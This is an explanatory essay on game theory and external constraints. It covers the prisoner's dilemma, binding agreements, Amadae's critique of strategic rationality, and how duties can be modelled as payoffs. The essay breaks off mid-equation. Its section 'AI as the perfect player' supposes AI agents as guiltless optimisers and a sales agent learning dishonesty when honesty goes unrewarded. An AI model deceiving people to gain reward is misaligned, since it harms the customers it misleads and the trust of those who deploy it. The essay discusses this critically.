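# Do rational agents accept external constraints? What game theory says about limits, commitment and enforcement

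## Players, payoffs and the places a constraint can enter a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision makers, each with its own aims, jointly determine an outcome. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern founded the field with their 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Economists have since used it to model auctions and wage bargaining, political scientists to model elections and arms races, and biologists to model evolution. Its models describe an agent by its possible actions, its beliefs and how it ranks the possible outcomes. This description doesn't include rules that the agent simply respects, and some critics, including the political theorist S. M. Amadae, conclude that a rational agent so described recognises no limit except force or the prospect of an outcome it ranks lower. To judge that conclusion,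 we need to know exactly what a game contains.

### One game, solved

A game has at least two players. A player can be a person, a firm, a country or a computer program, as long as it chooses among alternatives. Its option set is the list of actions it can take in the model. Each combination of the players' choices leads to an outcome, and each player has a numerical payoff for each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that player ranks higher.

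The most famous game is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) traces it to the spring of 1950, when a shortage of offices at Stanford put Albert Tucker, a visiting mathematician, among the psychologists. One of them asked him for a seminar on game theory, and he made up the game as an example. *The Republic of Beliefs* (Basu, 2018), a lecture on law and economics, gives it the following payoffs, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

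| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 7, 7 | 1, 8 |
| Player 1 defects | 8, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. Game theorists often label the four payoffs T for the temptation to defect alone (8), R for the reward of joint cooperation (7), P for the punishment of joint defection (2) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone (1). Any game with this layout in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

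If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 8 by defecting and 7 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating, which means that it does better whatever the other player does. Player 1 doesn't need to judge whether player 2 is trustworthy. If player 1 believes that player 2 will cooperate with probability *p*, defecting brings 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 6*p* on average and cooperating brings 7*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 6*p*, so defecting is better by one point whatever *p* is. Player 2 faces the same choice, so two rational players defect and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 7 they would each get if both cooperated.

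Most games have no dominant strategies, so analyzing them requires the idea of a best response, a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given choice by the other players. When every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, the combination is a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The mathematician John Nash introduced the concept in his 1950 doctoral thesis. In the table, joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 7 to 8 by defecting. The two cells where only one player cooperates are not equilibria either, because the cooperator can go from 1 to 2 by defecting. Joint defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 2 to 1.

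Van Damme (2014), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, reports one of Nash's own reasons for expecting rational players to end up at an equilibrium. Suppose a theory of rational play picks out a single solution and all the players know it. If that solution is not an equilibrium, at least one player does better by ignoring it, so the theory defeats itself. This argument requires a unique solution, and often there isn't one. In the stag hunt, two hunters who have lost sight of each other must each choose between hunting a deer, which takes both of them, and a hare, which takes one. A shared deer is worth 2 to each, a hare 1, and waiting alone for a deer 0. There is one equilibrium in which both hunt deer and another in which both hunt hare. What a hunter should do depends on what she expects the other to do, and the payoffs alone do not determine what she should expect.

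In these games each player acts once, so a strategy is just an action. In general, a strategy is a complete plan, with one action for every situation in which the player might have to choose. If player 2 in the prisoner's dilemma sees player 1's move before replying, player 2 still has two actions but now has four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy player 1, or do the opposite of player 1. Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. If player 1 has cooperated, player 2 gets 8 by defecting and 7 by cooperating. If player 1 has defected, player 2 gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Player 2 therefore defects either way. Player 1 can predict this, and so expects 2 from defecting and 1 from cooperating. Player 1 defects too, which leads to the same bad outcome as before.

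### What the numbers stand for

The payoffs 8, 7, 2 and 1 show only the order in which a player prefers the outcomes, not amounts of money or years out of prison. Replacing them with 100, 3, 0 and −50 would preserve that order, so the dominance argument and the equilibrium would stay the same. Payoffs also can't be compared between players, so two players who each get 7 are not necessarily equally happy. The sizes of the gaps between payoffs matter only when chance is involved, as in the calculation with *p* above, and theorists then need a scale that also records how a player ranks gambles.

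The ranking does not have to be selfish either. The consequence of a choice can be a sum of money, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* also lists winning and feeling guilty. By 1944, when the field was beginning, most economists had stopped treating "utility", their word for what payoffs express, as a measure of pleasure or well-being, according to *Adding a "Non-" in Cooperative Game Theory* (Graciani, 2023), a history of the field's textbooks. Under the definition that the economist Paul Samuelson made standard, an agent's utility is whatever its behaviour consistently tends to bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* acknowledges that this definition is circular and explains that theorists intended this because they wanted a concept that would apply to bees and countries as well as people.

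Unselfish agents can also face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two relief agencies draw on one reservoir, each concerned only for the people of its own district. If each ranks the outcomes as in the table, both will pump too much, though neither is selfish. Conversely, two people might stand to win 8 or 7 in cash and still not be in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would hate to cheat the other and so ranks joint cooperation first. In that case, the cash amounts don't reflect their preferences and shouldn't be used as the payoffs in the table.

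The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an economically rational player as one who can rank outcomes, can work out which actions lead to which outcomes, and selects the action that leads to the best one given what the others do. Both a miser and a philanthropist fit this definition, which answers the common complaint that game theory presupposes egoists. It does much less to answer the claim that rational agents recognise no outside limits. Each still takes whichever available action best serves their wants, and a rule matters to them only so far as it affects which action that is.

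### Agreements that bind, and agreements that have to hold by themselves

Suppose the two players can talk first and agree to cooperate. Whether the agreement binds them depends on whether we model the game as cooperative or non-cooperative. The economist John Harsanyi gave the usual definition in *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations* (1966). A game is cooperative if commitments (agreements, promises and threats) are fully binding and enforceable, and non-cooperative otherwise. At a 1994 seminar, published by Kuhn and colleagues, Harsanyi credited Nash with the distinction and said that only players in a cooperative game can fully commit themselves to a strategy.

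The names "cooperative" and "non-cooperative" game theory are misleading. Van Damme points out that players in both branches want the highest payoff they can get and differ only in what the model allows them to do. Players in a non-cooperative game can cooperate, provided their agreement is self-enforcing, which means that each party does best to keep it as long as the others keep it. An agreement between two hunters to go for the deer is self-enforcing, but an agreement to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is not, because a player who breaks it while the other keeps it gets 8 instead of 7.

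When the players move in sequence, the outcome depends on whether a promise binds, even though the payoffs and the players' reasoning stay the same. Suppose player 2 promises to copy whatever player 1 does. If the promise binds, player 1 gets 7 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so player 1 cooperates and both get 7. If it doesn't bind, player 1 knows that player 2 would respond to cooperation by defecting to get 8, so the promise changes nothing.

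Cooperative theorists mostly do not ask what makes an agreement binding. Their players, in van Damme's description, have access to a costless external mechanism that enforces agreements. The economist Debraj Ray (2007) writes of such an agreement in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, "Just how it is binding is not really up for discussion." Ray suggests that perhaps the parties will meet again and fear retaliation, or perhaps social pressure or a court holds them to their word. He does not believe that binding agreements are always possible. He defends the assumption as a division of labour, since his subject is which agreements people reach and whether these are efficient, and it seems reasonable for that purpose. But it does not help explain why a rational agent would comply with anything. A cooperative game in which everybody honours the contract is not evidence that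 rational agents honour contracts, because the theorist assumed from the start that they would.

Nash proposed connecting the cooperative and non-cooperative branches by modelling each step of the negotiation before an agreement as a move in a larger non-cooperative game. Game theorists call this the Nash programme. One could model enforcement the same way, with the judge and the police officer as further players who need their own reasons to act. Van Damme agrees with Nash that it should always be possible to model negotiations this way, but warns that the result may be too complicated to be useful. Graciani finds that current textbooks rarely mention the cooperative branch, and the critics' rational agent comes from the non-cooperative one.

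Even that agent faces one limit that its theorists take for granted. Van Damme notes that in a non-cooperative game, the model is complete and its rules bind the players. A player in the prisoner's dilemma can't forge the other's signature or bribe the referee, because the payoff table doesn't include those actions.

### Five ways to slow down a car

An external constraint is a limit on an agent's conduct that comes from someone or something other than the agent's own goals, such as a law, a locked door or a supervisor's order. In Basu's example, the German autobahns have no speed limit in 1970, and you drive at 120 kilometres an hour. In 1973, during the oil crisis, the government sets a limit of 100, and you drive at 100. Basu asks why your behaviour changed. The traditional answer in law and economics is that the new law changed the game. The objection, which Basu labels "ink on paper",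 is that a statute is only writing, and the car can go as fast as it did before. The change could have happened in at least five places in the model.

The constraint could be in the option set. If a device in the engine cuts the power at 100, the driver can no longer drive at 120. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that which actions count as available depends on the context of the analysis, and that a more detailed model may always revise the list. For example, a driver who knows how to disconnect the device has an option that a simple model leaves out.

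The constraint could instead be in the payoffs. The driver can still do 120, but she is fined for it, and she prefers 100 without a fine to 120 with one. Armies have used both of these first two kinds of constraint. In the traditional story, Cortez removed the option of retreat by burning his ships in Mexico. Most armies have no such means, so they shoot deserters. Their soldiers can still desert, but the punishment makes it a much worse choice than staying.

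The third place a constraint can enter is a player's expectations about what others will do. If the driver expects everyone else to keep to 100, driving at 120 would mean constant braking and overtaking, so 100 becomes her best response even when no police are around. The law then works by giving everyone the same expectation of what everyone else will do, as a shout through the trees might do for the two hunters.

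A constraint can also work through the agent's information. When the driver sees a low speed limit posted before a bend, she learns that the road's engineers think the bend is dangerous, and she slows down for her own safety. Her options and her ranking of outcomes stay the same, but she has changed her mind about which action leads to which outcome. Van Damme describes one way to model this, a 1968 construction of Harsanyi's in which a chance move at the start gives each player a private piece of information, and players can then draw conclusions from what others do.

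The last place a constraint can enter is the rule by which the agent chooses. On a straight, empty road at night, with no camera, no other traffic and no hidden danger, a driver would like to do 120 but does 100 because that is the limit, not because she has weighed the two speeds and found 100 better. As described, she does not fit the standard definition of a rational player. A theorist may reply that she evidently dislikes breaking the law and that her payoffs should include this dislike, which would move her case to the second place on the list. It is disputed whether that reply captures what she is doing or explains it away.

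Five drivers are all travelling at 100, and we can tell them apart only by changing something. The first speeds up if the device limiting the car's speed fails. The second speeds up if the speed cameras stop working, and the third when the surrounding traffic speeds up. The fourth speeds up on learning that the speed limit sign was left behind after roadworks. The fifth keeps to 100 in every case, as long as it is the law. The question is which of these drivers accept a constraint and which have only met an obstacle or a price.

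## The argument that strategic agents recognise no outside limits

In *Prisoners of Reason* (2015), Amadae argues that game theorists do not accept that a driver might keep to the speed limit on an empty road only because it is the law. She lists the motives they do not accept as valid: promises, commitment, fair play, doing what a situation calls for, and side constraints, which are limits on what a person may do to others in pursuit of any goal. In classical liberalism, the tradition of Adam Smith, people tend to keep their agreements once they are sure that others will too, whereas the strategic actor she describes breaks an agreement even after others have kept it.

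### Five prisoners

The police hold you and a fellow conspirator in separate cells. If you both stay silent, you each get one year. If you both confess, you each get five. If only one of you confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten. Amadae imagines five people in this position.

The Commando stays silent to protect her partner, her country and her honour, whatever the consequences. The Team Member sees that he might do better by confessing, but he asks what is best for the two of them and stays silent. The Platonic Reasoner believes that reason is universal, so two people in the same position must choose alike. Since joint silence is better than joint confession, he stays silent too. The Assurance Seeker would stay silent if she could be sure her partner would, but she confesses for fear of serving ten years alone. *Homo strategicus* works out that confessing means less time in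 prison whatever the partner does, and confesses.

Amadae reports that most game theorists endorse only the reasoning of *Homo strategicus*. But these five people are not all playing the same game. The Commando prefers silence whatever her partner does, so silence is her dominant strategy. Suppose the Team Member counts the total years he and his partner serve. If his partner stays silent, they serve two years if he does too and ten if he confesses. If his partner confesses, the total is ten either way, so he never does worse by staying silent. The Assurance Seeker wants to do whatever her partner does, which puts her in the stag hunt. A game theorist can accept all three as rational, given what they want.

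The Platonic Reasoner is a harder case, because he wants the same things as *Homo strategicus* but draws the opposite conclusion. Game theorists object that one prisoner's silence does not cause the other to stay silent. The economist Ken Binmore, in *Why all the fuss?* (2015), remembers his mother asking, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He would think to himself that he was not everybody.

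### The argument in steps

Amadae does not set her case out as a proof, but its parts fit together like this:

1. A rational agent values only outcomes, not the way they come about.
2. Its payoffs express every reason it has to act.
3. At each choice it takes the available action with the highest expected payoff, whatever it did or agreed to earlier.
4. An agreement changes neither its available actions nor its payoffs.
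5. Therefore no agreement gives it a reason to do anything it would not have done anyway, and neither does any other rule, unless somebody backs it with a cost or with force.

She traces the idea that only outcomes count to the way theorists measure value. Players rate each outcome as though a roll of the dice could equally well have produced it. To illustrate the idea that payoffs express every reason, she quotes a textbook by the game theorist Roger Myerson, in which each possible prize specifies everything the decision maker cares about. To show that an agreement changes nothing, she imagines the prisoners meeting and agreeing to stay silent. Back in their cells, they still prefer less prison to more and have no other basis for choosing within the game, so both confess. In her closing summary of the strategic outlook, only sanctions keep people to their agreements, and cheating is rational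 for anyone who can get away with it.

This reasoning works for the prisoner's dilemma, but it leaves out what players expect of each other. When two hunters agree to hunt deer, their options and payoffs stay the same, but each now has a better reason to hunt deer because each expects the other to. Expectations don't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the dominant strategy. So how widely the conclusion applies depends on how many real situations are prisoner's dilemmas. Amadae complains that theorists find the game almost everywhere. In one model she discusses, the buyer and the seller of a car each most want to end up with both the car and the cash. She also notes that the game theorist Steven Brams, who looked for games in the Old Testament, found at most two prisoner's dilemmas there.

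### What the 8 means

Game theorists have answered this kind of criticism before. When the philosopher Robert Solomon called game theory a disaster in ethics, Binmore (1999) replied in *Game Theory and Business Ethics* that no game theorist he knew practised what Solomon was attacking. He answers more fully in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007) that payoffs need not be selfish. A theorist who models players as maximising their payoffs assumes only that they pursue their goals consistently, whatever those goals are. Hudík, in *Homo Economicus and Homo Stramineus*, defends economics as a whole in the same way, arguing that selfishness was never the core of its model of behaviour and that the critics are attacking a straw man.

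Binmore goes further and builds the choice into the definition of the payoff. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes his procedure for filling in the table. Binmore first asks what player 1 would do if she knew that player 2 was going to cooperate. If she would defect, he writes a larger number for defecting than for cooperating, such as 8 and 7. He then asks what she would do if she knew that player 2 was going to defect. If she would defect again, he writes 2 for defecting and 1 for cooperating. The numbers therefore record her choices, and Binmore thinks it is nonsense to say that she defects because 8 is more than 7. A player who would cooperate if she knew the other was going to cooperate gets different numbers and is in a different game.

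On this account, the statement "player 1 defects" adds almost nothing to what the theorist has already put into the payoff table, and it isn't advice to be ruthless. Binmore sees no paradox in rational players failing to cooperate in this game, and compares them to strong swimmers who drown when thrown into a lake with their feet in concrete.

Lehtinen accepts that players in a prisoner's dilemma will defect, but not that this is true by definition. A player chooses between two actions without knowing what the other player will do. She never gets to choose between joint cooperation and joint defection, so nothing she does in the game could reveal that she prefers joint cooperation. The payoffs must therefore represent preferences she already has, and the dominance argument is needed to get from those preferences to defection. This seems right, and it makes "player 1 defects" a short inference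 from the table, not quite a tautology. It doesn't help the critics, because the inference still applies only to people with those preferences.

Amadae herself proposes testing whether two people are really in a prisoner's dilemma by asking whether each would still defect if they knew the other would cooperate. Binmore asks the same question before he writes down the payoff of 8. He and Amadae agree about who is in the dilemma but disagree about whether theorists check.

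### How the money gets back in

Amadae bases her claim that they often don't check on how they present the game. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, illustrate it with money. Each player gets $5 if both cooperate and loses $3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $6 and the other player loses $4. They turn dollars into utilities by setting $6 at 1 and a loss of $4 at 0, which makes $5 worth 0.9 and a loss of $3 worth 0.1. Luce and Raiffa acknowledge that this requires players who care only about their own money, and they expect some readers to find it "too gross an abuse of the utility notion". Amadae thinks later writers used the same shortcut without repeating the warning.

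Her most striking example is a "High-Stakes Prisoner's Dilemma" that the philosopher Richmond Campbell described in his introduction to a 1985 collection. If neither prisoner confesses, both go free with $1,000. A lone confessor goes free with $10,000, and the other prisoner dies slowly under torture. If both confess, both die quickly but painfully. Campbell concludes that two rational prisoners will confess and die. That follows only if each would have the other tortured to death for an extra $9,000, which Campbell takes for granted. Amadae points out that a reader may well rank freedom for both first, and that two prisoners who did so would be in a stag hunt with a frightening risk.

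The habit has a cause besides carelessness. The economist Robert Sugden (1991) points out that if rationality means only consistency, "rational-choice theory" is a tautology, because any theory of choice has to assume some consistent pattern. That definition protects game theory from its critics, but it is too empty to predict anything. A theorist who wants to predict whether two firms will cut their prices has to specify their payoffs, and profits are much easier to observe than scruples, so applied work goes back to measuring payoffs in money.

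The extent of the harm this does is harder to establish. Amadae concedes that experts know the caveats, and she doubts that most of them think the theory endorses predatory gain. She worries more about teachers who know the subject less well and students who never get past the introductory version. Mathiesen (1999), in *Game Theory in Business Ethics*, agrees with Binmore that critics misrepresent the theory, but asks why they keep making the same accusation. On this view, the custom of introducing students to the subject by showing them how two thieves reason is partly to blame.

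Amadae's evidence about students includes her own classes. In the podcast episode *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026, transcribed by StationLM), she reports that her Finnish students just cooperate and that foreign students are more inclined to take advantage. She says these were classroom simulations, not experiments. They can't separate the effect of learning game theory from the effect of growing up in a country where people trust each other.

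### Thin payoffs and thick payoffs

"Payoff" has two meanings in this dispute. On the thin reading, payoffs rank outcomes by everything the agent cares about, including honour and loyalty. On the thick reading, payoffs are the agent's own gains, such as money, food or years out of prison. The five-step argument needs the thin reading for one premise and the thick reading for another.

With thick payoffs, only outcomes count, because a sum of money is the same however somebody came by it, and an agreement changes no payoffs. An agent that wants only money and always takes the most profitable action will break any agreement it can profit from breaking. But the premise that payoffs express every reason to act fails, because it describes only one kind of agent, and no theorem of game theory shows that rational agents must be of that kind. The Commando isn't, and according to the economist Herbert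 Gintis (2005), real people also care about what other players get and how the game unfolds. He sees this as compatible with the thin idea of rationality, which requires only consistent preferences.

With thin payoffs, the premise that payoffs express every reason is true by definition, but an agreement can change the payoffs. Suppose two players have promised each other to cooperate, and each would so dislike cheating a faithful partner that the payoff for defecting alone falls from 8 to 6. Cooperating with a cooperator is still worth 7, so each does best to keep the promise as long as the other does. The agreement is now self-enforcing, without courts or police. The claim that only costs and force bind rational agents fits this example only if the dislike counts as a cost. But if every reason for keeping a promise counts as a cost, the claim rules nothing out.

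Amadae would object to this example. She allows that a person choosing alone might care about how she reaches an end, but holds that a player in a game can't, since players rate outcomes without regard to how they arise. That claim is too strong for a table like the standard one, where each cell comes about in exactly one way. Player 1 can reach the cell with the 8 only by defecting against a cooperator, and a player who hates doing that can rate the cell lower. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Joseph Heath have raised the further question of whether a number can stand for a duty. The premise that agents maximise afresh at each choice doesn't depend on what payoffs measure. Binmore accepts that premise, and the philosopher David Gauthier rejects it.

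Binmore's view of agreements is closer to Amadae's conclusion than his account of payoffs suggests. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), he describes two players who agree to cooperate and then cheat because nothing commits them. He sees no good evidence that people have internal mechanisms that hold them to their word, and points out that nearly all laboratory subjects end up defecting once they have played the dilemma for money ten times or so. He therefore considers only external devices, such as a legal contract or the fear of mockery. This argument rests on evidence about people playing for money, not on the definition of a payoff. The experiments suggest that money is a fair guide to what practised players want in a laboratory, but they give no reason to think that someone who keeps a promise at a loss has reasoned badly.

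### AI as the perfect player

In 2026, the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, applied the argument to AI. It interviewed Amadae for its podcast in January and called AI "the ultimate agent of game theory" on the episode page. Its article *The World That Game Theory Built* describes AI systems as perfect players, which never tire of optimising and never feel guilty about a ruthless strategy. In the same article, Amadae says that developers program AI to be a strategic rational actor. If so, AI would be a real example of *Homo strategicus*, and the objection that real people are more like the Commando would not apply to it.

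The argument first assumes that a system produced by an optimising process is itself an optimiser. Binmore points out that songbirds sing in early spring as though they had calculated the advantage of marking their territory, but evolution produced this behaviour, and the birds neither know nor care that it is rational. Training may likewise leave an AI system with habits that scored well, but no tendency to work out the best reply in a new situation. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular system has that tendency.

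The claim also assumes that the system's objective is thick. On this point, Amadae's worry has more force for AI systems than for people. A person who plays a game for cash still has her own scruples, but a developer who trains a sales agent has to choose what to reward, and completed sales are easier to count than honest ones. An agent that isn't rewarded for honesty may well learn to be dishonest. But that would result from a choice by the developer, who could also have penalised lying. Amadae seems to agree. In StationLM's transcript, she sees no reason why AI companies should be stuck with the orthodox form of rationality, and one of her hosts describes an attempt to train a model that does not distinguish between itself and others.

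Finally, contrary to the claim, an agent that feels no guilt can still have limits. Guilt is only one reason an agent might rank a broken promise lower. A developer can also restrict what a system is able to do, for example by building a chess program that can make only legal moves.

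## Whether payoffs can represent a duty

A theorist can model the driver who keeps to 100 on an empty road in an ordinary game by giving her a lower payoff for speeding. The same method works for almost anyone who seems to respect a rule. It treats them as maximisers like everyone else, with one more want. Whether it always works is partly a mathematical question, because not every pattern of choice fits a payoff table. Even when the choices fit, the theorist still has to explain what the payoffs mean.

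### Subtracting a penalty for breaking a norm

The simplest way to represent a duty in payoffs comes from the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom. *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995) sorts the statements that guide people's conduct into shared strategies, norms and rules. A shared strategy describes what people do in certain circumstances, such as "drivers here keep to 100". A norm adds that they must, may or must not do it. A rule also adds a penalty for not complying, such as a fine. Since a norm carries no such penalty, Crawford and Ostrom represent its influence by adding a term to the payoffs for what a player loses by breaking the norm or gains by obeying it.

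Suppose that in the standard example both players accept a norm against defecting, and that breaking it costs a player *w* points.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 7, 7 | 1, 8 − *w* |
| Player 1 defects | 8 − *w*, 1 | 2 − *w*, 2 − *w* |

Defecting is otherwise better by only one point, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy once *w* exceeds 1. If *w* is 3, a lone defector gets 5 instead of 8, and two defectors get −1 each. Both players therefore cooperate and get 7, but they haven't solved the prisoner's dilemma. They are playing an easier game, because a prisoner's dilemma requires T to be greater than R, and here T is 5 and R is 7.

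The effect of *w* also depends on which defections it applies to. A player who loses *w* only for cheating a cooperative partner still has to expect cooperation before she cooperates, but one who loses *w* for any defection will cooperate even with someone she knows is about to defect. If *w* is 3 for her and 0 for the other player, she gets 1 and the other gets 8. By her own ranking she has still made the right choice, because defecting would have left her with −1.

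The economist Timur Kuran interprets *w* as guilt. Tippit (2014) explains in *Modeling exogenous moral norms* that Kuran adds the intrinsic utility of a choice to its moral utility, which is zero if the choice meets the agent's standards and negative if it falls short. The agent maximises the total, so she may well choose the option that makes her feel guiltier. The model also covers people whose standards demand more than they can manage, which Kuran calls moral overload. For example, a man who believes he owes ten hours a week to his children and ten to his mother, but has only fifteen, will feel guilty whatever he does.

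If *w* is guilt, a player has a reason to get rid of it. Suppose that *w* is 3 and that a pill removes guilt but takes away half a point. She could take the pill, defect against a cooperator and end up with 7.5 instead of the 7 she would get by cooperating. Someone who keeps a promise because she owes it to her partner would refuse the pill, since defecting would still break the promise even if she felt no guilt. A theorist can model her too, by subtracting the 3 points for the breach itself instead of for the feeling. Taking the pill and defecting would then give her only 4.5. The same number can therefore represent two different motives, and we might not notice the difference until players have a way to remove their guilt.

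Lahno (2016) raises a more general difficulty in *Norms as Equilibria*. Once a bad conscience counts towards utility, avoiding it becomes an ordinary goal. The agent then conforms to a norm when this serves her goals, so the norm doesn't restrict her. Lahno also points out that under the norm of promise-keeping, everything depends on whether somebody made a promise, but the standard model can include this fact only if it changes the consequences or somebody's preferences. The theorist therefore has to add *w* by hand. The model can show what follows if a promise counts for 3 points, but not why a promise should matter.

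### Sympathy, commitment and the second-largest slice

Amartya Sen drew the distinction behind the pill example in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. If the thought of someone being tortured makes you ill and you try to stop the torture, you act from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If the thought doesn't make you worse off, but you try to stop the torture because it is wrong, you act from commitment.

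Sen illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy protests, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second replies that the first has no reason to complain, because that is the apple he got. This reply is fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend with the large one. It isn't fair if he would have taken it out of good manners, since he would then have been giving up the apple he wanted.

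The thin reading of payoffs puts everything an agent cares about into the ranking, so commitment becomes one more source of preferences. Sen objects that one ranking then has to describe what a person chooses, what she wants and what is good for her, although these can differ.

Sen later looked at patterns of choice as well as motives, arguing in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that people may care about the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party may be delighted when the host leads him to the most comfortable chair, though he would never rush to take it himself. The other options on offer can matter too. Suppose a woman likes cake but is too polite to take the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. If a large slice is added, she takes the medium one. No ranking of the three slices reproduces both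 choices, because the small slice would have to rank above the medium one in the first case and below it in the second.

Take an agent that picks exactly one option from every menu that can be made from a finite set of options. A single ranking reproduces all its picks if and only if any option it picks from a larger menu is also its pick from every smaller menu that includes that option. Economists call this condition contraction consistency. It is necessary because the top item on a list stays on top when others are crossed out. It is sufficient because the agent's choices between pairs then give the ranking. Those choices can't run in a circle, with *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. If they did, whichever option the agent picked from all three, it would reject that option in one of the pairs, which the condition forbids. The woman breaks the condition when she gives up the medium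 slice because the large one has gone.

Sen describes such people as choosing under self-imposed constraints. They first rule out the options they consider impermissible and then take the best of the rest. Sometimes a theorist can replace this procedure with an "as if" preference, a single ranking that leads to the same choices. This always works if the rule forbids the same options on every menu and every menu includes something permitted. The theorist moves the forbidden options to the bottom of the ranking. A rule against defecting meets both conditions in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating is always possible. If what the rule forbids depends on the rest of the menu, as with a rule against taking the largest slice, there may be no such ranking.

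The theorist can still represent her choices with payoffs by redescribing the options. Taking a medium slice is greedy when it is the largest on the plate and polite when it isn't, so the two cases could be separate outcomes with different payoffs. But if every option becomes a new one whenever the menu changes, choices from different menus can never conflict, and any behaviour counts as consistent. The redescription is reasonable here because we can say how the outcomes differ before she chooses, whereas inventing a new difference after every surprising choice would explain nothing.

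### Turning duties into outcomes

Moral philosophers call the same move consequentialising. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. A duty to keep promises can be put in this form by counting a broken promise as part of the outcome and ranking outcomes that contain one lower. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes the philosopher James Dreier's 1993 description of this method, which gives violations of an absolute duty a negative weight that takes priority over everything else.

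Counting breaches as bad isn't enough to represent many duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If all that matters is that broken promises are bad, two are worse than one and Abe should break his, which conflicts with common sense. Consequentialisers such as Douglas Portmore therefore give each person a separate ranking of outcomes. On this view, Abe has a special responsibility for his own conduct, so he should prefer two broken promises by other people to one of his own.

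Brown asks whether there are duties that no ranking can capture. He proves that a moral theory matches one complete ranking of outcomes, shared by everybody, exactly when it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** which outcomes a person may choose from a given set doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** in every situation, at least one act is permissible.
- **Dominance:** if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one situation, *y* is never right in any situation where *x* is available.

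Abe's duty violates agent neutrality, because it tells him to prevent his own breach and tells Bert to prevent Bert's. Brown concludes that no consequentialist theory can include this duty. Howard (2022) disagrees in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, arguing that people can share a ranking if they assess states in the first person, as in "I break my promise". Game theorists don't need to settle this, because they give each player separate payoffs and can make Abe's fall only when he breaks a promise himself.

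Moral dilemmas are harder to represent. The overloaded father may think it wrong to neglect his children and wrong to neglect his mother, so that whatever he does is wrong. But when a theorist ranks a finite number of options by payoff, at least one has the highest payoff, and a consequentialist has to call it right. Dreier replies that moral theories with such dilemmas are implausible. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, in which every option loses to some other option, but payoffs are numbers, and numbers can't be ranked in a circle. Kuran can describe the father's predicament only because he keeps moral utility separate from total utility. He uses the total to predict what the father will do, and the moral part to show that the father still falls short.

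Dominance rules out duties that depend on which other options are available, like the one about the largest slice. Brown's example is a lenient utilitarian, who may do anything that produces at least 80% of the greatest well-being available. If her options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 100 is permissible and the one worth 80 is not. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cut-off falls to 80, and the option worth 80 becomes permissible even though the one worth 100 is still available. A duty to make a reasonable effort probably works the same way, since what is reasonable depends on what else one could have done.

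### Duties that no gain can outweigh

A *w* of 3 keeps a player from defecting when defecting would bring her one extra point. If the temptation rises from 8 to 1,000, she defects, because 1,000 minus 3 is more than the 7 she gets by cooperating. Any finite *w* has this problem unless there is a ceiling on what the agent can gain. A judge who believes that she must never convict an innocent man means that no bribe would be large enough. The obvious way to model her is to make *w* infinite.

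This causes trouble as soon as there is any risk. If an action has a probability *q* of breaking the duty, its expected loss is *q* times *w*. When *w* is 1,000 and *q* is one in a million, the expected loss is a thousandth of a point, so the agent will accept the risk for a very small gain. When *w* is infinite, the expected loss is infinite for any *q* above zero, so no gain can justify the risk. The judge could never convict anyone, since she can never be certain of guilt. If every option carries some risk, they all have an expected payoff of minus infinity, so the agent has no reason to prefer a one-in-a-million risk to a near certainty.

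Giving each option two scores avoids the last problem. The agent first minimises the probability of a breach and uses ordinary payoffs only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts by the second letter only when the first letters match. Philosophers call this a lexical ranking. It distinguishes small risks from large ones, but since exact ties are rare, the ordinary payoffs almost never affect the choice. The agent would do nothing rather than cure a disease if the cure carried a two-in-a-billion risk of a breach and doing nothing carried a one-in-a-billion risk.

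An absolute duty of either kind conflicts with continuity, one of the axioms behind the use of expected payoffs. Suppose an agent prefers outcome A to B and B to C. The axiom requires that for some probability *p*, the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. Let A be worth 10 and B worth 7, and let C be a breach of duty worth −*w*. The agent is indifferent when

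10*p* − *w*(1 − *p*) = 7,

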